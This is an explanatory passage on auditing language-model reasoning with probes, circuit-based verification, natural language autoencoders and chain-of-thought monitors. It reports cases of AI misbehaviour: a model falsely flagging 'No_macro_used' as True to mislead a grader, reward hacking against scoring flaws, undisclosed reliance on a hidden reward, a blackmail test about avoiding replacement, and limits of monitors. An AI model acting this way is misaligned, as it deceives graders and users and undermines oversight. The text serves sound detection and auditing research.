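In one example from DeepSeek-R1, a question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90 percent before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. An auditor should be wary of citing that review of the options as the reason for the answer.

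The other question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe gave B the highest probability at first, and this reached 90 percent after the model had considered each option, apparently using Python 2 syntax. At step 38, the model considered the differences between Python 2 and Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction moved to a different answer. The later reasoning does seem to have mattered here, and the example shows that an answer can still change after the probe gives it a probability of 90 percent partway through a trace.

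Even a prediction that never changes doesn't prove that the later text had no effect, since the model might have changed its answer if that text had been different. Forced answering is somewhat better evidence, because it shows what the model answers without the rest of its reasoning. The researchers also tested the average effect of stopping DeepSeek-R1 early and using the probe's prediction as the answer. Stopping at 95 percent confidence on recall questions saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. Stopping at 80 percent confidence on science questions saved half the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy. So much of the later text rarely improves the answer, even on questions that require reasoning.

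Words such as "wait" do not reliably show when the model changed its answer. In 215 of 522 recall traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. The model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization in 2.0 percent of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. The paper's abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, which overstates a difference of this size.

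The timing was also inconsistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but not on science questions. In GPT-OSS, expressions of doubt tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed when the researchers varied the number of steps or the size of shift they counted.

The probe could predict larger models' answers to recall questions earlier in the reasoning trace. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. If this trend continues, more capable models will recall more answers immediately, and more of their written reasoning will come after the decision it is supposed to explain.

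This method needs a fixed set of possible answers. To follow the estimate in the customer retention thread, researchers could train a probe to predict which range the estimate will fall into, such as 50 to 60 percent. If the predicted range jumped after the model read the analyst's message, the auditor would have a reason to look there, but would still have to judge whether the message deserved that much weight.

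### Tracing the computation behind a step

If a probe flags a reasoning step, the auditor may want to know what went wrong inside the model. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They compare it to inspecting an execution trace, which programmers use to see what a program did before it failed.

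CRV first makes the model's computation easier to read. The researchers trained a substitute, called a transcoder, for the feed-forward network in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A transcoder learns to produce the same output as the network from the same input, but it uses a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as "multiplication". Because a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, it can replace that step, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input.

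The researchers then built an attribution graph for each reasoning step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens, and each connection shows how strongly one node influences another. The method works backwards from the output along the strongest connections. For the sum 5 + 9, a simplified graph might run from the two numbers through a feature for addition to the output "14".

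The researchers kept the parts of the graph that account for most of the influence on the output, typically 80 percent, and summarized them with a set of measurements. Some describe the whole computation, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the output. Others describe how active and influential the features are, or how densely the nodes connect. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these measurements to predict whether the step is wrong.

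The tests covered logical expressions built from true and false, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model labelled the steps and the researchers reviewed many of its labels by hand. The last column shows how many correct steps CRV wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the errors.

| Task | CRV, AUROC | Best other method | Linear probe | Correct steps flagged by CRV |
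|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| Word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

CRV beat every alternative, but it would be a poor way to search for errors in logic. Only 0.2 percent of the logic steps were wrong, or 20 in 10,000. A threshold that catches 19 of those 20 errors would also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

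The linear probe's 0.54 on arithmetic also looks low, given that Sun and colleagues detected errors in simple sums with over 90 percent accuracy. Their probes read the activation at the equals sign, while the probe compared with CRV averages activations over the whole step. The models and tasks also differ, but CRV's lead might be much smaller over a carefully designed probe.

The shape of the graph seems to matter least for detecting errors, despite the method's name. On arithmetic, leaving out the measurements of shape lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out the measurements of the features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.883.

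CRV also transferred poorly between tasks. On word problems, it scored 0.57 when trained on arithmetic and 0.44, worse than guessing, when trained on logic. A single classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as separate classifiers on arithmetic (0.91) and word problems (0.71), but scored only 0.65 on logic. An auditor would therefore need labelled steps from the kind of reasoning under review, and nobody has labelled enough steps like "the analyst's method is sound, so I will rely on the analyst's number."

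CRV's main attraction is that researchers can trace a flag to a specific feature. In one example, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly got 14 for the inner sum but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the flag to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to get 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

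This is better evidence of a cause than a probe score, because changing the suspected part changed the result. But two corrections don't show how often this works, and steering with specific features has often failed in larger tests. The correction also doesn't explain why the multiplication feature became active too early. The graph describes the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximate the original networks. An auditor should therefore check that the original model makes the same error for the same reason.

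Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes too much compute to be a practical live verifier. The compute matters less when an auditor with full access to the model checks one important step afterward.

### Turning an activation into a description

CRV and the answer probe address questions chosen in advance. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask may learn more from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic and used them to examine Claude models before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

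An NLA has two parts, both based on copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to recreate the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original h and the reconstruction ĥ:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

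The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training reinforces those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

Copies of the model produced nonsense when they first received activations in this way. The researchers therefore started by training both parts on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text before each activation. They measured progress as the fraction of variance explained:

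FVE = 1 − error/(error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs' FVE started at about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

An NLA can have a high FVE even if its descriptions are false. Its two parts could develop a private code in which "king" always stands for activations about taxes. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the NLAs don't seem to depend on exact wording. But these tests can't rule out a consistent false meaning, because "king" would still stand for taxes after translation to "roi".

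Other tests checked the meaning more directly, using five tasks where the researchers could predict what an activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

The researchers also tested whether descriptions match something the model uses. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the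 most common endings. This worked only about half the time, but it suggests that the description had captured part of a plan.

One case from the audit of Opus 4.6 resembles the problem of relying on the wrong source. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that number instead of the tool's output. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for 92 when the model wrote its answer. The answer was correct, but a user could have wrongly assumed that it came from the tool.

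In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

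### Details that the descriptions invent

NLA descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, and longer training didn't reduce that rate. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. An NLA description of a fabricated fact can therefore include other false details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found ways to judge which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

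Repetition shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because activations at neighbouring tokens have much in common and the verbalizer may make the same mistake several times. The researchers tested these rules only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the rules work equally well for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the claims an auditor would most like to verify.

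A topic's absence from the NLA's descriptions is also weak evidence that the model isn't thinking about it. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response, and the NLA's descriptions revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's own text did. The descriptions showed no such awareness even for tokens next to an explicit statement that the scenario might be a test.

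The choice of layer also matters. In another experiment, automated agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored. With an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model, the agents could identify this cause without access to the training data. The output of NLAs that read a later layer often described the model's individual habits but not the scoring system that explained them.

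A simpler tool may avoid some of the invented detail. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which converts an activation into a list of related words. The lens applies one fixed calculation at each layer, estimated from how small changes in activations affect the model's later computation. In early tests, it was better than previous versions at revealing intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. A list of words can still mislead, but it lacks the fluent sentences that might make a guess seem well supported.

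### Comparing probes with monitors that read the text

All these tools require access to activations, but in simple cases they may reveal no more than a careful reading of the trace would. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* reports that current language models can often handle simple detection tasks by reading the chain of thought, and that they have saturated existing monitoring benchmarks.

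Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues therefore designed nine harder tasks. Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting the effect of an intervention or estimating how its answers would vary over repeated attempts. They compared three kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the traces with or without examples, and with a simple classifier that weights words by how distinctive they are. For most tasks, the score was

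score = (share of positive cases identified) × (share of negative cases identified)

Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that always answers "yes" identifies every positive case but no negative ones, so it scores 0.

The probes and the word classifier succeeded most clearly at predicting whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. This is difficult because the model often reaches an answer and then keeps checking it, which it did 13 times in one trace. The researchers generated 50 continuations from each point and used only points where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the test by trace length and by question, so that a method couldn't succeed by only recognizing long traces. After training on non-mathematical tasks, every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematical puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, largely because it nearly always predicted that the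 model would stop.

The best probe or word classifier beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. Across the seven main tasks, the attention probe and the word classifier, which reads only text, were the methods that scored significantly above chance on average. Much of the advantage over GPT-5.2 may therefore come from training on labelled examples of the task, which doesn't require activations.

The researchers also chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 performed poorly, so we can't use the six-out-of-nine result to estimate how often probes would win on ordinary audits. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer monitor might do better. None of the nine tasks tests whether a model relied on an unreliable source.

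*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that on nine difficult tasks of this kind, human reviewers and monitors with carefully optimized prompts often did no better than chance. So a company can't assume that an experienced reviewer will notice what an automated reader missed.

Monitors that read activations still need more testing. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate, and deploy them, and AISI warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. For now, it makes sense to use probes and similar tools alongside monitors that read the text, and to confirm important findings by another method.

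### What an auditor should record

A useful record of a probe's flag contains enough detail for a second person to repeat the calculation and judge how much to trust the flag. A note that "the probe detected a hallucination" is almost useless to anyone who wants to check it later. The table shows a hypothetical record for the made-up survey in the customer retention summary.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
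| Input and output | Full message thread, system instructions and summary, with the model version |
| Token position | Tokens 84 to 91 of the summary, which contain the survey's publisher and date |
| Probe version | Fabricated-entity probe 2.1, layer 20, highest score among the entity's tokens |
| Score | 0.91 |
| Threshold | 0.60, set before the model wrote the summary |
| Tested error rates | 70% recall and 10% false positives on 2,000 labelled entities from similar summaries |
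| Outside check | A reviewer searched the publisher's catalogue and found no such survey |

The probe version matters because the same activation can get a different score from another probe, or from the same probe at a different layer. Recording when someone set the threshold guards against choosing it later to make a particular case look suspicious. The error rates should come from material similar to the case under review.

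The outside check provides most of the evidence, because at these error rates most flags would be false if only 5 percent of entities were fabricated. A failed search isn't conclusive either, since the survey might exist under another title. The reviewer should record where they looked so that someone else can look elsewhere.

The record should also include the output of any other tools the auditor uses, in the same detail. For an NLA, that includes the layer, all the tokens it described and several descriptions of each, because a single striking sentence could be made up. For a probe that tracks the answer, it includes the whole curve, not just the point where the prediction changed.

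The company should keep scores below the threshold as well. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether 130 flags came from 1,000 entities or 100,000. Complete scores also make it possible to estimate how common a fault is, even when many individual flags are wrong. If q is the share of entities that the probe flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, then

estimated share fabricated = (q − f)/(r − f)

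If a probe has 70 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate, a flag rate of 13 percent means the problem it detects is present in an estimated (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 5 percent, of cases. If the flag rate is 19 percent for summaries of market research, the estimate for those summaries is 15 percent. An auditor could then reasonably examine market research first, without knowing which flags are correct.

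These estimates depend heavily on the error rates measured in testing. If the probe's false positive rate on the company's documents is 12 percent instead of 10, the 5 percent estimate falls to 1.7 percent. If market research contains more of the obscure names that the probe wrongly flags, the difference between the two groups could disappear. Checking a random sample from each group, including unflagged entities, would show whether the difference is real.

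### Causes and motives

A record like this can show an auditor where to look and which kinds of case go wrong most often, but not why the model wrote something. In the case of the tool that returned 492, the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception, which someone could present as proof that Opus 4.6 meant to mislead the user. But these references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy and did not plan to deceive. That is also an interpretation, based on descriptions that are sometimes false.

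The evidence for a motive looks stronger in a case involving Claude Mythos Preview. The model's instructions prohibited macros, which are short pieces of reusable code, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions referred to the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's text mentioned neither a grader nor an attempt to mislead one. The script alone proves that the model broke the rule and made a false statement about it, so an auditor can report both facts without relying on the NLA and present the supposed motive as a hypothesis.

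Finding a cause requires changing something and seeing whether the result changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a prompt in which a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Normally, the model always gave one, but when the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. This comparison shows, without access to activations, that the formula changed the model's behaviour. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model represented that even numbers would earn a reward, which may explain the change. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edit to steer the model, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

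An auditor could test the retention summary similarly by running the thread 50 times with the analyst's impossible interval and 50 times without it. If the average estimate were 54 percent with the interval and 70 percent without it, the interval would be a cause of the low estimate. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the model had failed to detect the flaw in the interval, or had detected it and used the analyst's number anyway.
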